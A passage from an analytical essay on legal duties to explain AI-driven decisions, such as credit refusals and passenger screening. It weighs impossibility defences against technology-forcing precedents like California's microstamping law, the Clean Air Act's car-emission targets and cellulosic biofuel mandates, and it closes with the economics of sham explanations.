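Justice Chin agreed that courts cannot use the maxim to void a statute, but wrote separately because the majority had also ruled out exceptions. He noted that the certificate dealt only with patents, so the department had never decided whether anybody could comply. He thought a court could still excuse a manufacturer in particular circumstances that the legislature had not considered. Chin seems right about the certificate, and the majority declined to say whether the certificate had settled the question. But his approach would not have helped the gun makers,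 because they claimed that nobody could comply in any situation, and an exception that covers every situation amounts to voiding the law.

Lenders in a state that follows this reasoning would have to specify why they cannot explain a decision. If a fire had destroyed the records of one application, a lender could plausibly ask for an exception, since legislators who wanted applicants to get reasons probably did not have that situation in mind. But a lender that says nobody can explain a large neural network is making the gun makers' argument, and a court would tell it to take that argument to the legislature.

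### A list that stopped growing

Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2023) reports a federal judge's finding that no firearm maker in the world produces a microstamping pistol and that California's list had gained no new models since 2013. Manufacturers had got 32 semiautomatic pistols onto the list after the state began requiring two other safety features in 2007, but the microstamping requirement stopped further additions.

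Pistols already on the list could stay on sale without the stamp, but when a maker discontinued one, no newer model could replace it. AccurateShooter's *Federal Court Rules Against CA Micro-Stamping Requirement* quotes the trade association's count, which fell from 976 models to under 250 in 2022. Other industry figures put the fall at about half. The law was meant to produce traceable cartridge cases but had produced none, and it had kept older pistols on sale that were exempt from safety features the state required of new ones.

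Gun owners had more success with a constitutional challenge. In March 2023 the federal judge Cormac Carney blocked the microstamping requirement as a likely violation of the right to bear arms, partly because it kept Californians from buying modern handguns. Impossibility mattered in this case because a condition that no pistol met amounted to a ban on new pistols. An appeals court left this part of the order in place. CRPA's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026), a notice from the gun owners' group that brought the case, reports that 25 new semiautomatic models joined the roster on 3 September 2026. The state's appeal is still pending. CRPA warns that the roster would freeze again without the order, but the legislature has since removed microstamping from the roster's requirements.

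### A duty that waits for official findings

In September 2023, the legislature replaced the old requirement with a staged one. According to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*, dealers may sell semiautomatic pistols made, or delivered to them, from 1 January 2028 only if the pistols are certified as microstamping-enabled. This duty begins only if the department first finds that microstamping components are technologically viable, and that either the components are available at commercially reasonable prices or buyers can readily get pistols equipped with them. Edwards (2026) notes in *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?* that a single imprint is now enough.

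On 18 July 2025, the department found the technology viable. It concluded in its report that engraved firing pins can imprint a unique code on spent cartridge cases.

Whether this finding proves the gun makers wrong depends on what the law requires. The 2007 statute called for an imprint on each cartridge case. If that meant a readable code every time, a pistol that left one on only three cases out of four would fail. But an investigator who finds five cases at a crime scene needs only one readable code, so the same pistol can still be useful to the police. Its performance can therefore be evidence that compliance is impossible under a strict statute, even if it would show the technology to be viable under a less strict one.

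No outside body has confirmed the department's finding on a large scale. In August 2026 the US standards agency NIST sent Congress a letter reviewing existing studies, but it ran no tests of its own. CatOutdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol* reports that, according to NIST, nobody has run a large independent blind study, so reliable error rates are not available. Some studies found legible codes after as many as 2,500 rounds, but legibility varied with the pistol and the ammunition. A user can also remove the code with a sharpening stone and keep firing the gun. The passages of the letter that Pew Pew Tactical quotes mention "significant disagreement", which is more cautious than the site's presentation of the letter as a verdict that microstamping does not work.

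"Viable" can also be interpreted loosely. New Jersey's attorney general also declared the technology viable in February 2024. In a test for that office, only one of ten cartridge cases carried the complete code, according to Pew Pew Tactical.

The new law cannot punish anyone for failing to do something until officials have found it possible, which meets Fuller's objection. But the duty never begins if nobody offers the components at a reasonable price, so manufacturers that oppose microstamping have a strong incentive not to develop the technology. The legislature tried to avoid relying on them by having the state pay specialised component makers, whose parts a gunsmith can install. The department was supposed to award grants or contracts for this by 1 July 2026. A month later, Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights site, found no announcement that it had done so and noted that the statute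 sets no penalty for missing the date. The department has until 1 July 2027 to decide whether the components are commercially available.

California has since used a similar condition in a law against printing guns. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that the law's main requirement cannot start until the standards organisation ASTM acts. The EU rejected such a condition for the AI Act's high-risk rules in favour of fixed dates, which legislators can still move but inaction cannot delay.

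### Systems that authorities may not use

Courts can also hold an inability to explain a system against the party that wants to use it. An EU directive lets police units screen airline booking data before passengers fly or land. Software compares the data with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals, and an official must review each match. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, the EU Court of Justice considered whether this system respects fundamental rights. The court upheld the directive, a result that the digital rights group EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), but it restricted the software.

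The court based the restriction first on the word "pre-determined", which it held excludes machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review" (*A Directive altered beyond recognition*). The judges were also concerned that it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger (Verfassungsblog, 2023). She could then lose her right to an effective remedy in court, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees, and would find it hard to challenge the match as discriminatory. The official meant to review the match would also be unable to tell why the program had flagged her.

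The ban covers systems that modify themselves, but the concern behind it is opacity, and the two do not always coincide. A neural network that the police train once, approve and never change falls outside the wording of the ban, yet nobody may be able to say why it flagged a particular passenger. A scorecard that recalculated its points every night without review would break the rule, although anybody could read it. The unchanging network would also be unlawful if the court regarded opacity as a sufficient objection by itself, but the judgment does not settle this.

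Górski cites the judgment in a discussion of credit scoring, but the parallel is weakened by differences between lending and passenger screening. A loan applicant has approached a private firm, whereas a passenger has requested nothing and faces suspicion from the state. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the same court required an explanation of a credit assessment without prohibiting any type of model. A firm that cannot give that explanation may still be unable to use its model lawfully, but the reason would be its duty to explain rather than a ban on the model.

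France's Constitutional Council had already made a similar distinction for public agencies. Subject to conditions, *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld a provision of a data protection law that let agencies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case. The Council concluded from this that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

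In the French decision, the Council treated secrecy like a failure to understand an algorithm, because the claimant is equally uninformed in both cases. If an agency cannot disclose how an algorithm works without breaching a secret that the law protects, it may not rely on that algorithm alone. A benefits office could not buy a confidential scoring system, let it refuse claims automatically and then argue that the vendor's contract prevents an explanation.

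These conditions apply only when an administrative body makes a decision with no human involvement. An agency can therefore keep using an opaque system by having an official consider its output. The remaining protection depends on whether the official, who can't see the system's reasons either, can disagree with its recommendation.

### Complexity as an excuse in US credit law

In a May 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. The bureau rejected the defence that a technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

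A second circular, in September 2023, covered the sample form on which many lenders tick their reasons. A lender may not tick the closest item if it does not reflect the real reason. If an algorithm's result depended on what a customer bought and where, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents. This left lenders without a clear statement of how their regulator read the law, and applicants without a sign that it intended to enforce that reading. The duty did not change, because the circulars interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and could not add to it. The act contains no exception for complicated models, so a court could still reach the bureau's former conclusion from the statute and its regulation, without the circulars.

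This position is less severe than a ban on opaque models. The bureau would have allowed a lender to use a neural network if the lender could reliably identify the principal reasons for its decisions. Otherwise, the lender would have had to change something, and the model is usually the easiest thing to change.

### The argument from the choice of model

The bureau's reasoning contains a general reply to every lender that pleads impossibility. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

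1. The duty to explain attaches to a decision, such as refusing a loan.
2. No law obliges the firm to take that decision with an opaque model.
3. The firm could take the decision with a system that it can explain.
4. A firm may not excuse itself by an inability that it could have avoided.
5. The firm can therefore perform its duty, and if it fails to, the cause is its own choice of model.

The first step of the argument fits US credit law exactly, because that law requires lenders to give reasons however they reach a decision. Duties under EU data protection law and the consumer credit directive apply to automated processing. The argument still holds there, because a lender also chooses how much to automate.

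The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, which does not mean as accurate as possible. This answers a lender who might object that the requirement, together with its duty to assess borrowers properly, pushes it towards complex models. The credit directive also removes some of the temptation to use such models. As Górski notes, lenders must base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate. An opaque model often gets part of its advantage from hundreds of remote clues, such as an applicant's social contacts, and a lender that respects this limit has fewer of them to use.

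Courts already use reasoning similar to the fourth step. The Supreme Court of California discussed a Florida case in which the court excused a violation only where compliance was impossible "even in the exercise of reasonable diligence". Before adopting a model, a diligent lender would find out whether it can explain the model's refusals. The principle is harder on lenders that could not have known, such as a firm that installed its model before the duty existed or one whose vendor replaced a version the firm had learned to explain. In fairness, these lenders should get time to change systems, but not a permanent exemption.

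Most of the disagreement is about the third step, where "could" may refer to any explainable system, however bad, or only to one that does the job about as well. On the first reading, the statement is always true, because the lender could toss a coin and explain that perfectly, or it could stop lending. But by that standard, California's gun makers could also obey the 2007 law by selling no new pistols in the state, which is what they did. No duty attached to an optional activity would ever count as impossible, and the maxim would protect hardly anyone in business. The argument therefore proves something useful only on the second reading.

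For ordinary loans, the evidence supports this stronger claim reasonably well. Additive models and scorecards perform nearly as well as tree ensembles on typical credit data, and a scorecard can supply everything the law requires. But suppose a lender with 10,000 applicants can approve 6,000 using its ensemble and only 5,800 using a scorecard at the same default rate. With the scorecard, 200 fewer people get loans, but all 4,200 refused applicants get complete explanations, and some of them will discover an error or learn how to qualify. Legislators can reasonably accept that tradeoff. They would have more reason to hesitate if 2,000 fewer people got loans, and those people would probably include many with thin credit histories, who are hard to assess with a simple model.

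### Where no explainable system performs as well

Some tasks have no equivalent of the scorecard. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that classify emergency calls. In a hypothetical case, a neural network analyses a caller's voice and the breathing in the background and recognises 90 of every 100 cardiac arrests, while dispatchers working without it recognise 75. A scorecard can't be applied to raw sound until somebody has turned the sound into facts, and the network does better because it detects patterns nobody has written down. The emergency service could meet any duty to explain the network by giving it up, but then 15 more of every 100 cardiac arrests would not be recognised early.

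The conflict depends on how much explanation the law requires. Suppose the network rates a call as less urgent, the ambulance arrives late, and the patient asks for an explanation under Article 86. The service can describe the network's role from its own records. It may be able to identify some of the main elements of the decision by running the call through the network again with the background noise removed. It probably cannot explain the logic the network used to turn the sounds into a rating. The service could therefore keep using the network if the law required only a description of its role, but would have to stop if the law required the logic as well.

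Putting a person in charge doesn't fully solve the problem either. A dispatcher can explain her decision in words, but people are often wrong about their own reasons, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues noted. If the law accepts her account untested but rejects the network because nobody can verify its reasons, it replaces one kind of opacity with a more familiar one. There are grounds for this, since people can question her and hold her responsible, and her employer can retrain her. But these advantages don't make her explanation more faithful, and they have to be weighed against the missed cardiac arrests.

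The irrigation case suggests a better approach to such conflicts than the maxim alone. Courts can ask whether the legislature intended people to give up the activity if they could not perform the duty. In air passenger screening, the answer was yes for self-modifying systems. Explanations protect travellers against unfounded suspicion, and the police could still search with criteria that humans had approved. It is much less plausible that legislators who wanted patients to know why an ambulance was late would have accepted more delays as a result. A court could then read the duty as requiring the best explanation available. Judges have less room to do this where a statute is explicit. The legislature would then have to write the exception, as South Korea did when it limited its duty to what is technically feasible.

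This exception invites abuse, because every vendor will call its model irreplaceable. A court or regulator could apply Kahn's presumption to such claims, assuming that an explainable system performs well enough unless the firm shows otherwise with a comparison on its own data. The comparison would have to use the strongest explainable model that a competent team can build, since almost any neural network looks indispensable next to a poorly built scorecard. The firm should also have to repeat the comparison at fixed intervals, because both interpretable models and explanation methods keep improving. A claim of necessity that was true when the emergency service bought its network may be false by the time a patient asks for an explanation.

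## Laws that require technology that does not yet exist

Legislators sometimes require something nobody can yet do so that someone will work out how. Legal Planet's *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature’s Authority*, a blog post on the gun makers' defeat, calls such demands the "defining feature" of technology-forcing law. Its author had co-written a brief in the case for a group of environmental law professors. If current methods cannot meet a duty to explain AI decisions, its supporters can likewise defend it as a spur to research. Some earlier laws of this type succeeded and others failed, for reasons that bear on whether a duty to explain would work.

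### How a forcing law works

A technology-forcing law sets a target that current technology cannot meet, a deadline and a penalty for missing it, and usually offers some relief if the technology is not developed. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, note that the target can be either a result, such as a limit on pollution, or a particular technology that firms must perfect. Either way, regulators need to know which technical routes look promising and how capable the industry is. If they misjudge this, firms may develop something needlessly expensive or fail to develop anything that works.

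Relief from these laws is hard to design because firms will wait for it if it is too easy to get. *Impossibility*, a 1974 comment in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, distinguishes two pleas a polluter might make: that compliance is technically impossible, meaning nobody has demonstrated a method on a commercial scale, or that it is economically infeasible, meaning a method is on sale but paying for it would end the activity. Under the US Clean Air Act, a factory could get a one-year postponement only if it had tried in good faith to comply, the technology was unavailable, it limited the harm in the meantime, and its operation was essential to national security or to public health or welfare.

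### A 90% cut in car emissions

Carmakers' own researchers reported in 1957 that the most promising device for removing hydrocarbons from exhaust was the catalytic converter, which sets off chemical reactions that make exhaust gases less harmful. Dexter (1979) recounts in *Case Study of the Innovation Process* that when California pressed carmakers to use such devices, they said in March 1964 that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them converters from outside suppliers. By August the carmakers had found that they could fit their own controls, without converters, to 1966 models.

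Federal law was less strict, since statutes of 1965 and 1967 allowed only emission limits that existing technology could meet. The responsible cabinet secretary told Congress in 1967 that the technology had "tended to meander along" until regulation sped it up. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the carmakers settled.

In December 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require steep cuts in car emissions. New cars had to emit 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models by 1976. Each car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. Manufacturers could not sell a model that failed certification, so the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could in theory shut down the industry.

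A manufacturer could get only a single one-year suspension. To get it, the manufacturer had to show that effective technology was not available in time, and an independent study by the National Academy of Sciences had to be consistent with that claim. The EPA also had to find that the firm had made "all good faith efforts" and that a suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.

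### The dispute over one year

Five manufacturers applied for the suspension in 1972, and the EPA refused them all. Of the 500 test vehicles it had data on, only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the full 50,000 miles. The agency adjusted the data using assumptions about fuel, maintenance and wear, and predicted that the companies could comply. General Motors had not tested the most promising type of converter on its cars, so the agency took readings from cars with no converter and estimated the effect of a converter that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested.

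International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler went to court. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Leventhal (1973), writing for the appeals court, held that the companies' road tests showed the technology to be unavailable unless the agency could show that its prediction was reliable. The agency had not done so. It had based its prediction on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

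Leventhal also compared the harm of wrongly granting a suspension with the harm of wrongly refusing one. An unnecessary suspension would do modest environmental harm, because 1974 cars already had to be much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. A mistaken refusal could disrupt an industry on which about one job in seven depended. An EPA official had argued that a mistaken refusal would be easier to correct, since the agency could relax the limits later. Leventhal answered that relaxing them late would punish the firm that had done best, which seemed to be Ford. If Ford retooled for the strict limits and General Motors then failed to meet them, the government would probably relax them for everyone, leaving Ford with cars that performed worse than its rivals'.

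The court told the EPA to reconsider within 60 days instead of granting the suspension itself. It described the suspension as a "safety valve" that allows a regulator to enforce the main rule more firmly. That reasoning is persuasive here because the alternative penalty was not credible. Leventhal wrote that the government would undoubtedly never use its power to close the car industry.

The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reproduces the agency's second decision, of 11 April, which granted the year's delay but set interim limits. The limits for California, which bought about a tenth of new American cars, were strict enough to require converters on all new passenger cars there, so manufacturers would learn to mass-produce converters before fitting them nationwide. The process also gave the government better information.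 Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* studies the EPA's hearings and technical assessments of 1972 to 1975 as a way of producing knowledge for regulators, carmakers, suppliers and consumer advocates.

### What the car law delivered

The table gives emissions in grams per mile. The Volvo figures come from a California test of a car with a three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants. They allow for 50,000 miles of wear.

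| Pollutant | 1970 limit | Original target | National limit in 1975 | Volvo, June 1976 | Full 90% cut required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 4.1 | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 2.8 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | None | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | 0.17 | Relaxed to 1.0 in 1981 |

General Motors put converters on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75% and Ford on 70%. Congress and the EPA kept postponing the full targets, even after the Volvo had met all three while American carmakers were calling them impossible. The dates in the last column follow Lee and colleagues, though Dexter gives 1982 for carbon monoxide. In 1990 Congress ordered a further 60% cut in nitrogen oxides by 1994, which equals the 0.4 grams it had originally wanted by 1976. Cars today are 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and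 its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

The law therefore succeeded, but years late and after several retreats. Another rule from 1970 was less successful with the same companies. The federal road safety agency ordered carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically, in practice with airbags, by July 1973. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags before giving up, and Chrysler did not make them standard in its domestic cars until 1988. Lee and colleagues cite the economists Gerard and Lave, who attributed the difference to the safety agency's power to postpone its own deadlines, whereas longer delays to the emission limits needed an act of Congress. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the technology, and of getting carmakers and suppliers to develop it together, also mattered.

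Lee and colleagues also found that patents for emission control and for safety both rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s. Regulation can evidently stimulate invention for years without putting the inventions into use.

### Fuel that nobody made

In 2007 Congress required refiners and fuel importers to buy rising volumes of cellulosic biofuel, a motor fuel made from switchgrass, farm waste and similar plant material. Nobody was yet producing it commercially. Each year the EPA had to project the next year's output and, if the projection was below the volume in the statute, lower the requirement to match.

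| Year | Volume in the statute | EPA's projection | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 million gallons | 5.0 million | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 million gallons | 6.6 million | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 million gallons | 8.65 million | About 20,000 |

The law sets volumes in "ethanol-equivalent" gallons, which adjust for energy content, and the 2012 projection was 10.45 million of these. *AFPM petitions EPA to waive 2012 cellulosic mandate* (Schill, 2013) quotes a refiners' association that used data from the EPA's tracking system to put 2012 output at 20,069 gallons, all exported. *D.C. Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (Nason, 2013) gives a figure of 22,000. Either figure is about a quarter of 1% of the projection. Refiners that could not buy the fuel had to buy credits instead, which amounted to a fine.

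The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, challenged the 2012 projection and won. The EPA had openly factored in its wish to promote growth in the biofuel industry. Williams (2013), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the court that Congress had asked for an accurate forecast, so the agency could not deliberately accept a greater risk of overestimating than of underestimating. He also objected that the pressure fell on the wrong industry, and summed up the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." He called refiners "captive consumers", whereas the biofuel producers had the expertise, the plants and the prospect of profit.

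The ruling struck down only the projection and left the statute's volumes in place. The EPA then dropped the 2012 requirement, as a refiners' statement in Advanced Biofuels USA's *EPA Zeros Out 2012 Cellulosic RVO* confirms. For 2013, the statute called for a billion gallons, and EPA's *Regulation of Fuels and Fuel Additives* (2013) projected 6 million. The EPA later lowered that year's standard again to match what producers had made.

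Williams's contrast between refiners and carmakers needs some qualification. Refiners had money and chemical engineers, and could have invested in biofuel plants. Carmakers relied heavily on other firms. Dexter credits the core technology of the three-way converter to companies outside the car industry, especially catalyst manufacturers. But carmakers could redesign the engine around a supplier's device or avoid the device, as Honda did with an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Refiners had no such choice, because the law named the fuel they had to buy.

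The two cases suggest that technology-forcing laws work best when the regulated firm can develop the technology or has real influence over those who can. Officials also need a target they can measure, a deadline that reflects a known technical route, and a way to grant relief without abandoning the target. Cellulosic biofuel shows that a measurable target is not enough by itself, since gallons were easy to count.

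### Who could develop better explanations

A bank that rents a closed language model is in much the same position as a refiner. It cannot inspect the model's internals or change how the developer trains it, and most of the people who could invent a better method work for developers, universities or specialist firms. The bank pays the fine for an inadequate refusal letter, which may barely affect the developer. An employer with thirty staff that buys a hiring tool may be worse off, because it has far less bargaining power over its vendor than General Motors had over a catalyst supplier.

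But a bank, unlike a refiner, can comply by switching to a scorecard, which requires no scientific advance. For ordinary lending, the duty therefore encourages vendors to invent only if they lose enough sales to make research worthwhile. Those losses would quickly hurt a company that sells only credit scores, but banks may be a small part of a general-purpose model developer's business.

EU law puts its strictest demands on the wrong parties if the aim is to force advances in technology. It allows for the state of the art when setting duties for providers, who could improve the models, but not for lenders, who often cannot. The providers' duties resemble the American car laws before 1970, which followed existing technology and did little to advance it. The *SCHUFA* judgment is better suited to forcing advances because it places a duty to explain on the credit agency that built the score.

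### Whether "explained" can be measured

The car law set limits in grams per mile, to be met on a prescribed test over a fixed mileage. When the catalyst maker Engelhard ran a converter for 50,000 miles and announced that it had met the 1975 standards, Ford objected that Engelhard had used special fuel and oil and had not followed the official driving cycle. Leventhal doubted that ordinary drivers would pay for the maintenance that the EPA's prediction assumed. These disputes were about how to measure emissions, but everyone agreed on what was being measured.

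There is no similar agreement about explanations. An applicant needs one that is faithful, understandable and useful for contesting or reversing the refusal, but improving one of these qualities can worsen another. A complete list of three hundred influences could be more faithful than a list of four but much less useful. If regulators combined these qualities into one score, they would have to decide how much each one counts, as Sovrano and colleagues did when they ranked methods for the AI Act. Firms would then aim to score well.

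Narrower targets are easier to measure. For example, an audit could rerun loan applications with changed facts to measure how often refusal letters omit an important factor. A limit on that error rate would resemble an emission limit, because lenders could try to meet it with any model. But the limit would cover only the principal reasons for a refusal. Nobody has an accepted unit for how well a firm has explained the "logic involved" or an AI system's "role". If a technology-forcing law used those terms, courts would have to decide case by case whether the required technology existed.

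### Deadlines for research

When an agency mandates technology that does not yet exist, American courts require it to identify the major steps still needed and give plausible reasons for thinking the industry can complete them in the time left. This standard, which Williams quotes, applies "in the absence of theoretical objections" and does not require proof that the technology will arrive on time. It is also a good test for laws that require explanations.

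Some demands can be ruled out immediately because more time would not make them achievable. The informativeness theorems, for example, imply that no deadline can make SHAP values informative about a decision tree of unlimited depth. Most duties are less demanding. There are plausible steps toward identifying the principal reasons behind a language model's credit decisions: making reruns of each application repeatable, finding a reliable way to handle free text, and checking the results on new cases. A deadline of a few years looks reasonable for this duty.

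Such a list is much harder to write for a full account of a large network's internal computation. Researchers have traced how networks perform some narrow tasks and described many individual neurons, but they do not know which further steps would explain a whole credit decision. Network designs are also changing. Carmakers in 1975 were cutting emissions from much the same piston engine they had built in 1970, whereas a method that works on today's language model may have to work on a different design before the deadline arrives. AI agents that help with the research could shorten the wait, but nobody can give a regulator a dependable date.

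### Relief without abandoning the target

Lenders' duties to applicants include no equivalent of the Clean Air Act's one-year suspension, so a lender that cannot comply has to stop using the model or break the law. The AI Act's allowance for providers, by contrast, never expires and requires no proof of good-faith effort. A temporary suspension would work better in both cases if the firm had to publish its test results, show what it had tried and give applicants some protection in the meantime, such as a fresh decision by another method. The regulator would also need an independent technical body, as the National Academy of Sciences was under the Clean Air Act, because otherwise the firms asking for relief would supply most of the evidence.

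The timing of relief also matters. Because the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules late, a provider that had already accepted lower accuracy to make its system easier to interpret must now compete until December 2027 with rivals that waited. Leventhal worried about this kind of unfairness to the leader. The delay also gives firms a reason to doubt the next deadline, as carmakers learned to do with the airbag rule.

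### Whether legal pressure would pay for research

The best argument for requiring explanation technology that does not yet exist is that too few customers currently pay for good explanations. Suppose two vendors sell equally accurate credit models, and one spends €5 million to make its explanations more faithful. If banks cannot see the difference and regulators do not test for it, that vendor has only raised its costs. A legal test for faithfulness would give that vendor an advantage, because banks would need the better product.

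Similarly, suppliers had state-certified catalytic converters in 1964, but no carmaker was willing to fit them. A decade later, the law had brought converters into volume production. It had also gained an unexpected ally in General Motors, which had invested heavily in converters, about $215 million by one estimate. When Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to keep the emission limits frozen, General Motors told Congress that the converters were ready. Firms that have paid to comply with a rule have a reason to defend it against firms that have not.

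Explanation laws have already had a small influence on research. Two proposals from 2026, the ranking by Sovrano and colleagues and the explanation cards, address compliance with the AI Act but mostly assess existing methods or make them safer to rely on. The leading teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind give safety as their reason for studying models' internals.

Investment may not produce the technology either. According to the EPA, venture capitalists alone invested more than $3.4 billion in advanced biofuel companies between 2007 and mid-2012, yet cellulosic biofuel output in 2012 was about 20,000 gallons.

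Firms also tend to comply in the cheapest way they can. Congress had hoped the 1970 amendments would push carmakers to study new types of engine, but they put most of their effort into the catalytic converter, a device attached to the exhaust of the existing engine. Lenders under a duty to explain their decisions would probably fund better scorecards, record-keeping and software that reruns applications long before they funded research on neurons. That would be good for loan applicants, but legislators who want to advance the science of large networks would have to put the duty on the developers and set a target that cheaper methods cannot meet. They would also have to test the result themselves, because an unfaithful explanation can read exactly like a faithful one, whereas instruments can detect the pollution from a failed converter.

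## What firms do when they cannot comply

A lender that cannot explain its model's refusals to applicants can switch to a model it understands, reorganise its procedure so that the duty to explain no longer applies, withdraw the product, or send a letter that only looks like an explanation. The last of these is sham compliance, conduct that meets the form of a duty without serving its purpose. A lender may do this in good faith, for example by sending out false reasons from explanation software whose output it never checks.

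### When a sham is cheaper

Some invented figures show how a lender that cared only about money would choose. Suppose it would cost €3 million to replace its neural network with an interpretable model and €0.2 million to install software that produces unchecked explanations. The fine for a false explanation is €15 million. If p is the chance of being caught, the sham is cheaper on average when

$$0.2+15p<3,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<\frac{2.8}{15}\approx 19\%$$

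The sham costs €1.7 million on average if the chance of being caught is 10%. At 30%, it costs €4.7 million, which is more than the honest option.

The threshold depends on the other costs. If a lender that is caught must also replace its model, the threshold falls to about 16%. If it does not have to replace the model, but the interpretable model would cost another €2 million through worse lending decisions, the threshold rises to 32%. With a fine below €2.8 million, the sham would be cheaper even if the lender were certain to be caught.

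The relevant risk is the chance of being caught at any time while the lender uses the model. If an inspectorate has a 5% chance of catching the lender each year, that risk is 18.5% over four years and 22.6% over five, so a lender that plans to replace its model after four years has slightly more to gain from the sham than one that plans to keep it for five.

A legislator who wants to deter sham compliance has to raise either the fine or the chance of detection. Raising the fine takes only a vote, but raising the chance of detection is harder, especially when the offence is a false explanation. Many firms obey the law without calculating the expected fine, and a bank may fear damage to its reputation more than a fine.

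### Why false explanations are hard to detect

The person with the strongest reason to complain usually cannot tell that anything is wrong. An applicant told that her debts were too high can check how much she owes, but not whether her debts led to the rejection.

A customer can more easily complain that an explanation is missing or too thin than that it is false. The customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* made the first kind of complaint. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, recounts that an Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the company had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it could not. The litigation took years, and a more polished explanation might have ended the dispute much earlier, whether or not it was true.

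Outsiders could pool many letters and look for contradictions, such as two nearly identical applicants whose letters imply opposite treatment. But Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showing that local explanations are hard to audit in hindsight. One reason is that close matches are rare. Thirty yes/no facts can distinguish about a billion kinds of applicant. If those facts were independent and evenly split, 100,000 refusals would contain only about five pairs of applicants who match on all thirty.

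An auditor who can rerun the model has a much better chance of detecting a sham, because she can create a near-identical applicant and compare the results. She needs stored applications, a preserved version of the model and staff who know how to test it. Protecting employees who report a sham would also help, as would scrutinising vendors that supply many lenders, since a fault found at one customer is probably present at the others. Even with these measures, recognised methods disagree, so a lender can defend a doubtful list of reasons by pointing out that one of those methods produced it.

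### How explanation duties affect credit models

Explanation duties appear to have influenced which models lenders choose, although other pressures have favored the same models. Logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, had become the usual basis for credit scorecards by the 1990s. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports that regulated retail lenders have not abandoned it, and attributes this to its probability outputs, readable weights and acceptance by regulators. Lenders may also have kept it out of habit or because it is cheap to run, so its survival does not show how much explanation duties influenced their choice.

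Banks that have adopted AI seem to avoid the most opaque options. ECB Banking Supervision (2025), the part of the European Central Bank that supervises the euro area's largest banks, summarised 13 workshops on how banks use AI. The banks had experts review their models' parameters, used explainability tools to monitor whether results were plausible, and did not let models keep learning after deployment. They differed on what explainability meant. In its newsletter, ECB Banking Supervision reports that the banks mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring, but warns that the sample was too small to represent the whole sector.

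Legislators could also reward simpler models. The consultancy iason reports an ECB proposal that linear and logistic regression used for credit scoring should generally not count as high-risk under the AI Act. A bank that switched from tree-based models to logistic regression would then avoid the Act's high-risk duties, though it would still owe applicants an explanation under data protection and consumer credit law. The exemption would make it less expensive for banks to use models they can explain honestly. But if it covered only these linear models, it would give banks no reason to choose additive models, which people can also read and which are often more accurate.

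### The accuracy lost by switching

Whether €3 million is a realistic price for switching depends partly on how many good borrowers and bad debts the simpler model would miss. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are meaningful facts in a table and have been properly prepared.

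One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted equally well. Complexity can also reduce accuracy in practice. If the people entering the data get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by seeing what the models were doing and correcting the data than by changing algorithms.

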